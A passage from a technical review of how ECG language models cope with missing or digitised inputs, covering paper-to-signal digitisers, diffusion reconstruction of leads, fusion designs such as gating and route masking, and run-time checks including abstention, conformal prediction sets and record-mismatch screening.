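| *Paper to Pulse* | LUDB | 21.39 | 9% |

The last column converts each average SNR into an error size. The studies allow different amounts of sideways shift before scoring, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between scans and photographs is much too large to be explained by this. Qasmi and Ali warn that a single average can hide total failure on one kind of damage, and the winning entry's fall from 12.15 to 0.57 dB is a clear example.

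The Norwegian printouts ran at 50 mm per second, so each heartbeat is twice as wide as at the more common 25 mm per second. This probably explains part of Open ECG Digitizer's higher score on them. Its average error on these printouts was 0.019 mV for scans and 0.043 to 0.051 mV for photographs, so a photograph's error can be half the size of a 0.1 mV ST elevation.

Training on drawn images doesn't solve the problem of reading ECGs from real paper. Krones and colleagues' model reached 17.02 dB on their own drawn images, about 5 dB more than on the Challenge scans. A version trained on over three times as many images, with more kinds of damage, scored even lower on those scans, at 4.20 dB.

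Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-in-the-Loop*, found larger failures in a hospital archive. They ran three published digitisers on 428 scanned ECGs from patients with thickened heart muscle. The Challenge winner's program produced poor signals for 84.2% of them, Open ECG Digitizer recovered an average of 2.5 usable leads per image, and ECGMiner returned nothing. Li and colleagues were promoting their own system and ran these programs on default or recommended settings, so some tuning might have helped. A hospital would still need to test a digitiser on its own paper ECGs before relying on it.

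#### The effect on diagnosis

A low SNR does not always mean a wrong diagnosis. The Challenge team BAPORlab entered both the digitisation and diagnosis tasks. Its SNR fell from 5.49 dB on the ranking scans to 1.47 dB on the wider set, but its diagnosis F1 fell only from 0.73 to 0.66. Some teams with negative SNRs also came close to the best diagnosis scores. They may have classified the image directly, but Reyna and colleagues think the problem is more likely to be SNR as a measure. SNR gives most weight to the tall QRS peaks, which matter less for many diagnoses than a slight change in the ST segment.

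Because of the same weighting, a digitised ECG can have a good SNR and still contain a dangerous error. Herman and Smith (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Image Quality in AI-enabled ECG Digitization*, describe a poor scan that set off a false alert for ST-elevation myocardial infarction, which better digitisation corrected. They note that doctors judge the ST segment and T wave in proportion to the QRS, so cutting off part of the QRS can make an ordinary ST segment look too high. The winning Challenge program sometimes missed the QRS peaks in this way.

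Measuring the effect on diagnosis directly would be more useful than reporting another SNR. *ECGtizer* (2024) partly does this by also checking clinical measurements and the performance of other AI programs on the recovered signals. Nobody seems to have published GEM's or ECG-R1's accuracy with a digitised signal in place of the original, so it is unclear whether either model would do better with one than with the image alone.

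### What a printout cannot give back

Even a perfect digitiser recovers only what the printer plotted. The common printout shows 37.5 of a recording's 120 lead-seconds, but a program can calculate some of the rest. Any two limb leads determine the other four:

$$\text{III} = \text{II} - \text{I}, \quad \text{aVR} = -\frac{\text{I} + \text{II}}{2}, \quad \text{aVL} = \text{I} - \frac{\text{II}}{2}, \quad \text{aVF} = \text{II} - \frac{\text{I}}{2}.$$

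These formulas are very accurate in practice. *Learning ECG Image Representations via Dual Physiological-Aware Alignments* (2026) compared calculated limb leads with recorded ones in three public collections and found SNRs that typically exceeded 40 to 50 dB, which means errors of 1% or less.

During the first five seconds, the common printout shows at least two limb leads at any moment, so a program can use formulas to fill in all six. During the last five, the only limb lead it shows is lead II, from the rhythm strip, which is not enough to calculate the others. No such formulas exist for the chest leads. The total therefore rises from 37.5 to 50 lead-seconds, and the other 70 stay lost. Some older machines recorded the leads at different times, so the formulas may fail on their printouts even for the limb leads.

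A signal-and-image model still expects a full signal array, so the program has to fill the gaps. Zeros produce flat stretches that were absent from training on complete signals. Repeating the printed 2.5 seconds produces a normal-looking lead, but any extra beat in that segment appears four times, and any that occurred later is left out. *Masked Training for Robust Arrhythmia Detection from Digitalized Multiple Layout ECG Images* (2025) instead trains the model that reads the ECG with parts of the signal masked.

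### Filling in missing leads with a diffusion model

A learned model can generate the missing part instead. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026), which compares models on incomplete physiological data, tested this on PTB-XL. It filled the gaps using a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible trace remains. It then compared three classifiers trained on the completed ECGs with the same classifiers trained on ECGs that had zeros in the gaps.

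| Classifier | 20% of each lead missing | 50% of each lead missing | 20% of leads absent | 50% of leads absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | +0.004 | +0.014 | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| Flex-MoE | +0.024 | +0.038 | −0.007 | −0.028 |
| ShaSpec | +0.004 | +0.001 | −0.008 | −0.021 |

The figures show the change in ROC-AUC from filling in missing signal with the diffusion model instead of zeros. The diffusion model raised ROC-AUC when there were gaps within a lead and lowered it when whole leads were missing. Some of the changes are within the variation between training runs, but the losses for Flex-MoE and ShaSpec with half the leads missing are clearly larger. *MuteBench* treats each lead as a modality, so even its harder test left the classifier with part of the ECG signal.

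The design of the diffusion model explains the pattern. It processed each lead separately and was trained only on gaps of 20% or 50%. When half a lead remains, the model can continue the patient's heart rate and beat shape across the gap. When the whole lead is absent, it receives no signal from the patient and can only generate a generic trace. A classifier can learn that a row of zeros means a missing lead, but a generated lead looks like a real recording from the patient.

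This weakness is specific to one reconstruction design. If each lead has an even chance of being absent, at least two of the six limb leads remain in 57 out of 64 ECGs, or 89%. In those ECGs, the formulas above could have restored the missing limb leads almost exactly. A diffusion model that used the other leads might also estimate a missing chest lead reasonably well.

### Generated features that carry a label

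*Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) generates a missing input and tells the model that the input was generated. The August study includes no ECGs and predicts death in hospital using notes and 17 regular measurements, such as heart rate, from the first 48 hours of intensive care.

The model doesn't try to write a missing note or invent a heart rate. It generates feature vectors of the kind that an encoder would have produced. If the measurements are missing and $H_N$ holds the vectors from the notes, the model calculates

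$$H_M = \mathrm{CrossAttn}(G, H_N, H_N),$$

where $G$ is a set of learned query vectors, each of which takes its own weighted average of the notes. The model then adds a learned label to each block:

$$\tilde{H}_M = H_M + L_{\text{generated}}, \qquad \tilde{H}_N = H_N + L_{\text{observed}}.$$

Two further sets of learned vectors indicate to the later layers which input is missing and help them select the relevant hours. Yang and colleagues tested these parts on MIMIC-III, an older version of MIMIC-IV, with the measurements removed. Their main score, AUPRC, summarises how well a model picks out the patients who die. Random guessing would score about 0.125, since about one patient in eight died.

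| Parts in use | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5383 |
| Generated features only | 0.5566 |
| Observed-or-generated labels only | 0.5572 |
| Generated features and labels | 0.5695 |
| All four parts | 0.5853 |
| All except the generated features | 0.5597 |
| All except the labels | 0.5700 |

Labelling an input as missing helped the model about as much as generating features to replace it, and doing both helped more than either alone.

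The substitute did not make up for the missing evidence. On MIMIC-IV, the model scored 0.5587 with both inputs, 0.5202 with only the measurements and 0.4509 with only the notes. It had the best AUPRC among the single-input models in both cases, but by just 0.005 with the measurements and 0.013 with the notes. With both inputs, it scored 0.018 below the model that Yang and colleagues built it on.

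Yang and colleagues also used modality dropout in training, at rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Performance with a missing input didn't rise or fall steadily with the rate, and they recommend a moderate to high one. They argue that a low rate gives the model too little practice with incomplete cases, while a very high rate leaves too few complete cases for it to learn how notes and measurements relate. ECG-R1's rate of 0.5 is in the middle of the range they tried. However, they chose which input to drop based on which one would be missing in the test, and a hospital often can't know that in advance.

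### Reconstructions that hide the absence

A good reconstruction makes a missing input harder to notice. Once a program has filled in the signal, a check for missing inputs finds both present, and nothing prompts the model to flag uncertainty. If the reconstruction is wrong, the model can give a wrong answer without warning.

Digitisers differ in how they treat parts of a trace they can't read. Open ECG Digitizer leaves them blank, which affected 0.21% of the samples in the Norwegian images. The Oxford system uses the rest of the line to fill in parts hidden by stains or glare, and McIntosh and colleagues describe the results as "smooth and plausible waveforms". The filled-in line may be right, but it could also remove the only abnormal beat on the page. Competition rules can encourage such guesses. In the 2024 Challenge, a team's score fell in proportion to the samples it left blank.

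Visual quality is a poor guide to accuracy. Li and colleagues rated 98% of their own system's archive results "Excellent" using a measure of how smooth the trace was, but on drawn PTB-XL images, for which they had the original signals, the average correlation between recovered and original signals was only 0.28. They attribute much of this to an unavoidable limit of paper, but Open ECG Digitizer reached 0.987 on real scans, so a fault in their system or in the comparison seems more likely. Li and colleagues also tried general chatbots as inspectors, but even the best one picked the more accurate of two results only about 64% of the time.

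A hospital can't measure the error for an individual patient either, because that would require the missing original signal. *TrustFlow-ECG* (2026) notes a similar problem with cleaning up noisy recordings, where the true error can be measured only against a clean reference, which is usually unavailable.

A rebuilt input can also create false agreement. If the signal was rebuilt from the image, a crease in the paper that looked like ST elevation would appear in both, and a doctor may take the match as confirmation. Comparing the model's signal-only and image-only reports would have the same flaw, because both reports would depend on the same image.

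Explanations can mislead in a similar way. Yang and colleagues report that, for one intensive care patient, the generated measurements contributed most to correcting a wrong prediction of death to one of survival. They describe these measurements as the main complementary evidence, but all of that evidence came from the notes. Their method labels the generated features for the model, and a doctor also needs to know which features were generated. An ECG report based on a digitised printout could name the original image as its source, list the leads and seconds that the software calculated or filled in, and base no finding on those parts alone.

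## Fusion designs and run-time checks for incomplete inputs

A hospital can use a model that combines only the available inputs, instead of filling in the missing ones. Researchers have built several such models for clinical data, but they are either classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, or models that predict a single number. None of them writes reports as GEM and ECG-R1 do. A hospital can also add checks around an existing model that catch a missing input before the model answers or flag the answer afterwards.

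### Four ways to combine what is present

The simplest design keeps the channels independent. It encodes each input separately and merges the results at the end, for example by averaging them. If $S$ is the set of inputs that are present and $f_k$ is the encoder for input $k$, the merged vector is

$$z = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} f_k(x_k).$$

Dividing by the number of inputs present keeps $z$ at its usual scale, whereas a plain sum over twelve leads would shrink by about half if six were missing. No encoder uses another's output, so a missing input doesn't affect how the others are encoded. The drawback is that the model can compare two inputs only after reducing each to a summary.

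The ShaSpec model splits each input's features into a part shared with the other inputs and a part specific to that input. If one input is missing, the model uses the shared features from the others instead. This should suit an ECG signal and a clean image of it, which contain nearly the same information, but nobody seems to have tried it on such a pair.

A mixture of experts contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them for each case. *LONGMOE* (Rahman, Kumar and Maass, 2026) describes a version in which the router gives each expert $k$ a score $s_k$ and selects the expert with the highest score. Experts can then specialise in different combinations of inputs. There are three possible non-empty combinations of a signal and an image, but 4,095 of twelve separate leads.

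Flex-MoE replaces a missing input with a learned vector from a "missing-modality bank" and has separate routers for complete and incomplete cases, while FuseMoE masks the missing input. LongMoE copies the patient's features from the previous visit if that visit had the input, and otherwise estimates them from the inputs available now. Copying makes sense for Alzheimer's disease, the main use Rahman and colleagues had in mind, because the disease progresses slowly. Copying ECG features could be dangerous, since a patient having a heart attack might get the features of last year's normal trace.

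The fourth design is a gate, a small network that gives each input a weight. The weights add up to one, and a missing input should get a weight near zero. Routes apply the same idea to combinations of inputs.

### Switching off routes that use a missing input

*Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and Wu, July 2026) describes a ten-route model for intensive care patients. Its inputs are measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results ($L$), clinical notes ($N$) and chest X-ray images ($I$). Three routes use one input each, and one uses all three inputs. The other six use ordered pairs, such as $N \leftarrow L$, in which the measurements adjust the features of the notes.

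Each route $r$ produces a vector $e_r$. Its activation $\alpha_r$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the route applies to the patient, and its coefficient $R_r$ measures how much it matters for the outcome. The coefficients add up to one, and the model bases its prediction on

$$d = \sum_r R_r\,\alpha_r\,e_r.$$

When an input is missing, the model disables every route that uses it and rescales the remaining coefficients. If $A$ is the set of routes still active, the rule in its simplest form is

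$$R'_r = \frac{R_r}{\sum_{q \in A} R_q}.$$

The next table applies the rule to invented coefficients.

| Route | All three inputs | X-ray missing | X-ray and notes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | 0.15 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| $N$ | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0 |
| $L \leftarrow N$ | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0 |
| $N \leftarrow L$ | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0 |
| The six routes that use the X-ray | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

Without the X-ray, the coefficients of the active routes sum to 0.45, so the coefficient for $L$ becomes 0.15 / 0.45 = 0.33. The rule needs no retraining and also shows how much of the original weight depended on the missing input, here 55%.

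Hooman and colleagues trained the model only on patients with all three inputs, then disabled routes in the test. The scores are ROC-AUCs.

| Inputs in use | Death in intensive care | Average of 25 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements, notes and X-ray | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Measurements and notes | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Measurements and X-ray | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Measurements | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Notes | 0.71 | 0.69 |
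| X-ray | 0.65 | 0.64 |

When the notes were missing, the model predicted deaths better if it also ignored the X-ray. It scored 0.76 with the measurements alone, so at least 0.06 of the 0.10 lost without the notes was dependence loss. The paper's description of the overall pattern as graceful degradation is too generous for some diagnoses. Without the notes, F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.12 for acute cerebrovascular disease (such as stroke) and from 0.57 to 0.29 for disorders of the heart's electrical conduction.

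Attention layers already rescale their weights in this way, but GEM still lost accuracy without its image. Rescaling keeps the combined vector at a normal size but doesn't train the remaining parts to work without the missing one. Jin and colleagues' Interleaved Modality Dropout provides that training.

### MuteBench

The broadest comparison of these designs is MuteBench, by Zheng and colleagues. It covers six models and nine datasets, with more than 390,000 samples of ECGs, heart sounds, sleep recordings, intensive care records and wearable sensor data. Each model ran on each dataset under five conditions: complete data, 20% or 50% of inputs missing, and gaps covering 20% or 50% of each input. Each combination was run with three random seeds, for a total of 810 runs.

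The table gives the ROC-AUCs for two of the datasets, with complete data and with half the inputs missing.

| Model | Design | PTB-XL, complete | PTB-XL, 50% missing | MIMIC-IV, complete | MIMIC-IV, 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | Independent channels | 0.838 | 0.803 | 0.782 | 0.708 |
| MIRA | Independent channels | 0.830 | 0.813 | 0.741 | 0.681 |
| ShaSpec | Shared and specific features | 0.865 | 0.846 | 0.656 | 0.615 |
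| Flex-MoE | Mixture of experts | 0.772 | 0.707 | 0.760 | 0.696 |
| FuseMoE | Mixture of experts | 0.677 | 0.602 | 0.811 | 0.736 |
| Maestro | Mixture of experts | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.805 | 0.729 |

When whole inputs were missing, the mixture-of-experts models had the largest average loss in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and missing rate. Both exceptions were on WESAD, which has only two sensors. On PTB-XL, FuseMoE lost 0.075 at the 50% missing rate. Having many possible combinations of inputs could make it harder for experts to specialise, but this can't fully explain the losses, because these models lost more on sleep recordings with five channels (0.089) than on PTB-XL with twelve (0.058).

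A model's score can drop a lot when inputs are missing and still be higher than other models' scores. Maestro's ROC-AUC fell by 0.035 on PTB-XL with half the leads missing, but it was still the highest of the six. Averaged over all datasets and types of missing data, Maestro scored 0.825, compared with 0.796 for CLIMB, the next best. A hospital choosing a model should therefore compare scores with inputs missing, as well as the size of the drop.

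The PTB-XL results provide little evidence about losing an entire ECG signal or image, because the benchmark removes only single leads from that dataset. The MIMIC-IV results are more relevant, because that dataset's four inputs include images, ECGs and text, and the benchmark removes them whole. With half the inputs missing on MIMIC-IV, average scores fell by nearly the same amount for mixtures of experts (0.072) and independent channels (0.067). ShaSpec's score fell by only 0.041, but it scored lower with complete data than FuseMoE did with half its inputs missing.

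Zheng and colleagues also trained each model with the same kind and rate of missing data used to test it. GEM had no such training, and a model trained only on complete data would probably lose more performance. In one smaller test, they removed leads only during testing. They kept the weights of three models trained on PTB-XL, replacing only the final layer, which they fitted to complete ECGs from another collection, Chapman-Shaoxing.

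| Model | Complete | 50% of leads missing, in the test only | Loss | Loss in the main benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | 0.832 | 0.799 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| ShaSpec | 0.766 | 0.753 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.070 | 0.046 |

The losses were about 1.5 to 2.4 times as large as in the main benchmark on the same collection. A lack of training on incomplete inputs may explain this, but these models were also trained on a different set of ECGs.

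MuteBench includes no language models. Its classifiers received images and text as vectors that other networks had already calculated, so it tests only how a model combines its inputs. It can't show whether a mixture of experts would help or harm a model that writes ECG reports.

#### Model size and curriculum dropout

Model size does not explain the order of the losses. The six models ranged from 1 million to 806 million parameters, but the order stayed the same when Zheng and colleagues retrained one model of each design at a similar size, between 7.5 and 12.5 million parameters. On PTB-XL with half the leads missing, the retrained ShaSpec fell from 0.900 to 0.872, CLIMB from 0.858 to 0.819 and Flex-MoE from 0.763 to 0.711.

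The control gave a different result on WESAD, where ShaSpec lost 0.067 and Flex-MoE gained 0.006. On both datasets, ShaSpec still had the highest score when inputs were missing, partly because it started higher. Size had almost no correlation with the loss across the six original models (−0.03), but six models are too few to rule out an effect.

Maestro also used curriculum dropout, a form of modality dropout that starts at zero and rises to 40% over the first ten passes through the training data. The paper concludes that this helps within the range of dropout rates used in training. As an example, it reports that Maestro's ROC-AUC on PPG-DaLiA, a wearable-sensor dataset, fell from 0.956 to 0.931 with 20% of the channels missing and to 0.864 with 50% missing.

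The evidence for that conclusion is weak. At the 20% rate, well within the training range, Maestro lost 0.025, more than every other model except FuseMoE. The training data for the 50% test also had half their channels missing. If the dropout was applied on top of that, Maestro had trained with up to about 70% of its channels missing, and the test fell within that range. A version of Maestro without the dropout would give a fairer comparison.

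### When a gate detects the loss but the error remains

Detecting which input is missing does not guarantee a good answer from the remaining one. *CardioFusion-AI* (Krishnan and Janakiraman, 2026) compared eight designs for estimating heart rate from an ECG and a pulse sensor, which measures blood flow with light. The designs shared the same type of encoder, and the comparison used synthetic eight-second signals and five training runs per design. The table gives the average error in beats per minute.

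| Design | Both sensors clean | ECG missing | Pulse missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG only | 1.86 | 14.34 | 1.48 |
| Pulse only | 1.49 | 1.47 | 15.02 |
| Fixed average | 2.39 | 7.01 | 5.77 |
| Learned merging of features | 2.53 | 6.95 | 7.28 |
| Fixed weights on two estimates | 1.98 | 6.86 | 7.24 |
| Cross-attention | 1.24 | 3.17 | 2.97 |
| Gate | 1.52 | 5.38 | 3.85 |
| Gate with a signal-quality score | 1.98 | 4.36 | 1.56 |

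The three designs that treat every case alike (the fixed average, the learned merging and the fixed weights) were off by 5.77 to 7.28 beats per minute when one sensor was lost. A model trained on the surviving sensor alone was off by about 1.5. The surviving signal was clean, so the extra error was dependence loss. It occurred even though the training data included about 44 examples with each sensor missing.

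When either sensor was missing, both gates gave over 98% of the weight to the other. With the pulse missing, the gate that also received a quality score nearly matched the ECG-only model. With the ECG missing, this gate correctly relied on the pulse, but the heart-rate estimate was still off by 4.36 beats per minute. Krishnan and Janakiraman suggest that the pulse encoder had learned too little because this gate gave the ECG at least 97% of the weight whenever both sensors worked, but they did not test this explanation.

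The gates also failed to respond to damaged inputs. The quality-score gate gave a clean ECG a weight of 0.975 and a severely noisy one a weight of 0.980. A similar gate in an ECG model might therefore detect a missing image but still rely on a badly creased one.

None of the planned comparisons between cross-attention and the gates was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The gap between the fixed designs and the single-sensor models is much larger than the variation between training runs, but it was measured on artificial signals and a simple task.

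### Checks before the model answers

Run-time checks do not change the model, so a hospital could add them to GEM or ECG-R1 without retraining. Most of the evidence for these checks comes from other kinds of model.

| Check | Evidence from ECG language models | Evidence from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether an input is present | None found | A quality score on synthetic ECG and pulse signals |
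| Telling the model what is absent | An instruction in ELF's prompt, not tested separately | General chatbots |
| Abstaining | A few prompts to ECG-LLM | Image-and-text models and clinical classifiers |
| Prediction sets | None found | Classifiers of digits, sentiment and humour |
| Screening for parts that disagree | None found | A small text model for ECG records |

The most direct check is to inspect the input with ordinary software before the model runs. The software can catch an empty file, a row of zeros or a blank placeholder by confirming that the signal has twelve leads of the expected length, that the voltages vary and that the picture is not a single colour. If a check fails, the software can refuse to request a report, or request one from a model trained for the remaining input. It should also base its attachment count on the files it has checked, because the false attachment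 counts in *Mirage* made chatbots more likely to describe images that were not there.

A missing signal is harder to detect when it appears as noise than when it appears as zeros. Krishnan and Janakiraman simulated a lost sensor as low-level noise and applied a standard test of whether the signal contained a plausible, regular heartbeat. The test passed 27% of the windows with no ECG signal and 14% of those with no pulse signal. A hospital would need to test its check for missing signals on the output of its own disconnected machines.

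Some developers rely on the language model to detect which inputs are present. *ELF* (2026) prompts the model to detect whether its input is text, an ECG signal or both. This instruction alone doesn't seem to stop the model from answering without an ECG, since Patch ELF still scored about 40 without one.

When an image is known to be missing, the program can add a notice to the prompt. Researchers sometimes omit this notice in tests, as in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), because Asadi and colleagues found lower accuracy with it. That concern doesn't apply in a clinic.

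### Abstaining

The only direct evidence on abstention (declining to answer) in ECG language models is the small check of ECG-LLM by Selivanov and colleagues.

The form of the request can change how often a model abstains. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model for images and text, on 200 skin images with the main lesion covered. When asked directly for a diagnosis, the model abstained in 12% of cases and otherwise tended to diagnose basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. It abstained in 72% when it had to describe the image first. ECG-R1 also describes the trace before giving a diagnosis, but its training examples always ended in a complete report, so describing the trace first may not be enough to make it abstain more often.

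Training can have a larger effect. In the refusal experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, it reduced the image model Aya-Vision-8B's share of invented answers from 65.2% to 11.6%. The trained model declined only 3.5% of questions that had a valid image.

Software also has to distinguish a refusal from a failure to respond. In the same study, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 78.9% of questions without an image and 38.4% of questions with one. The limit of 128 output tokens may have cut it off before it wrote an answer. Ahmed and colleagues did not count empty responses as abstentions, and a hospital program shouldn't treat them as evidence that the model noticed a missing ECG.

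A classifier can abstain by sending its least certain cases to a doctor. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, 2026) found that this can make results substantially worse in models that combine several kinds of intensive care data. The models were often uncertain when they were right and confident when they were wrong, especially about less common conditions, so deferral can send doctors the correct predictions and keep the errors. Average performance measures can hide this problem, so a hospital would have to check each diagnosis separately, with and without the input that may be missing.

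### Prediction sets that widen

A model can also give a set of possible answers that grows when the model has less information. Conformal prediction bases the size of the set on past errors, so that the set contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) uses a separate threshold for each combination of available inputs.

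Each input contributes evidence for the possible answers, and a missing input contributes none. If $K$ is the number of possible answers and $E$ is the total evidence, the remaining uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{K}{K + E}.$$

With five possible answers, $u$ is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when $E = 45$. Every candidate answer $y$ then gets a score

$$r(y) = 1 - \pi_y + \lambda u,$$

where $\pi_y$ is the model's probability for that answer and $\lambda$ sets the influence of the uncertainty. A low score means that the answer fits well.

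To set the threshold for cases with only a signal, for example, the method scores the correct answers in a separate group of signal-only cases. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th-smallest score. The prediction set for a new case contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold for that case's combination of inputs.

Suppose that an ECG model gives atrial fibrillation a probability of 0.5, atrial flutter 0.3 and a normal rhythm 0.2. Ignoring the uncertainty term, each score is one minus the probability, which gives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. If the threshold is 0.6 with both inputs, the prediction set contains only atrial fibrillation. If it is 0.75 with the signal alone, the set also includes atrial flutter. The set widens even though the model is no less confident, which makes it useful for monitoring when the model's probabilities don't reflect the missing input.

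Using a single threshold to choose the set of possible answers can work badly when an input is missing. In a test that paired images of digits with spoken digits, the set included the right answer in 89.3% of cases with both inputs but only 66.7% of cases with one missing. Separate thresholds raised the second figure to 88.9%, but the average set grew from 1.79 to 5.65 of the ten digits. A list of five or six diagnoses out of ten would rarely help a doctor decide on treatment, though it would show that the model had too little information.

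The guarantee holds on average over similar cases, not for each patient. It also requires future cases to resemble those used to set the threshold. Moayedikia removed inputs at random, but patients without an ECG image may differ from those with one, so a hospital should set the threshold using its own incomplete cases. About 100 cases per combination of inputs give a stable threshold, which is manageable for a signal and an image.

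The method does not yet suit written reports. It chooses one answer from a fixed list, but an ECG can support several diagnoses at once. None of its tests used clinical data.

### Screening for records whose parts disagree

A presence check will pass a record that contains another patient's ECG. Khan and Siddique (2026), in *SHIFT-M3*, screen for such errors by comparing two texts about an ECG, the clinical report and an interpretation written by GPT-4o. A small network turns each text into a vector, $z_A$ and $z_B$, and calculates a conflict score:

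$$s = \frac{1 - \cos(z_A, z_B)}{2}.$$

The score is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Khan and Siddique used 784,680 ECG records based on MIMIC-IV-ECG and created errors by swapping texts between patients. They set the threshold so that 5% of correct records would trigger the alarm.

| Test pair | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Correct pair | 5% |
| Report from another patient | 97.6% |
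| Report from another patient with the same normal or abnormal label | 97.7% |
| Half of the interpretation's word features from another patient | 90.3% |
| Texts from two visits by the same patient | 87.0% |

Even a 5% false alarm rate creates a lot of work when errors are rare. If one record in 1,000 were wrong, screening 100,000 records would find about 98 of the 100 errors and flag about 5,000 correct records.

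Khan and Siddique count the 87% on texts from different visits as false alarms, since both texts belong to the right patient. But many of those alarms would be useful for a signal-and-image model. Pairing today's signal with last year's image is an error even for the same patient, because the two may show different conditions.

The detection rates may be lower for real errors. GPT-4o had access to the clinical report when it wrote the interpretation, so a correct pair is likely to share wording. After the researchers masked the shared words, detection of complete swaps fell to 83.3%. Detection of a more realistic partial error, which joined halves of two interpretations, fell from 73.7% to 31.5%. Two patients with similar ECGs can also have nearly identical reports, and the screen cannot detect a swap between them.

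SHIFT-M3 doesn't check the voltages or the ECG image, so if both texts described the same ECG but the attached signal came from someone else, it wouldn't detect the mismatch. A signal-and-image model would need a different comparison, such as digitising the image and matching its heartbeats to the recorded signal. That comparison works only if neither input was rebuilt from the other.
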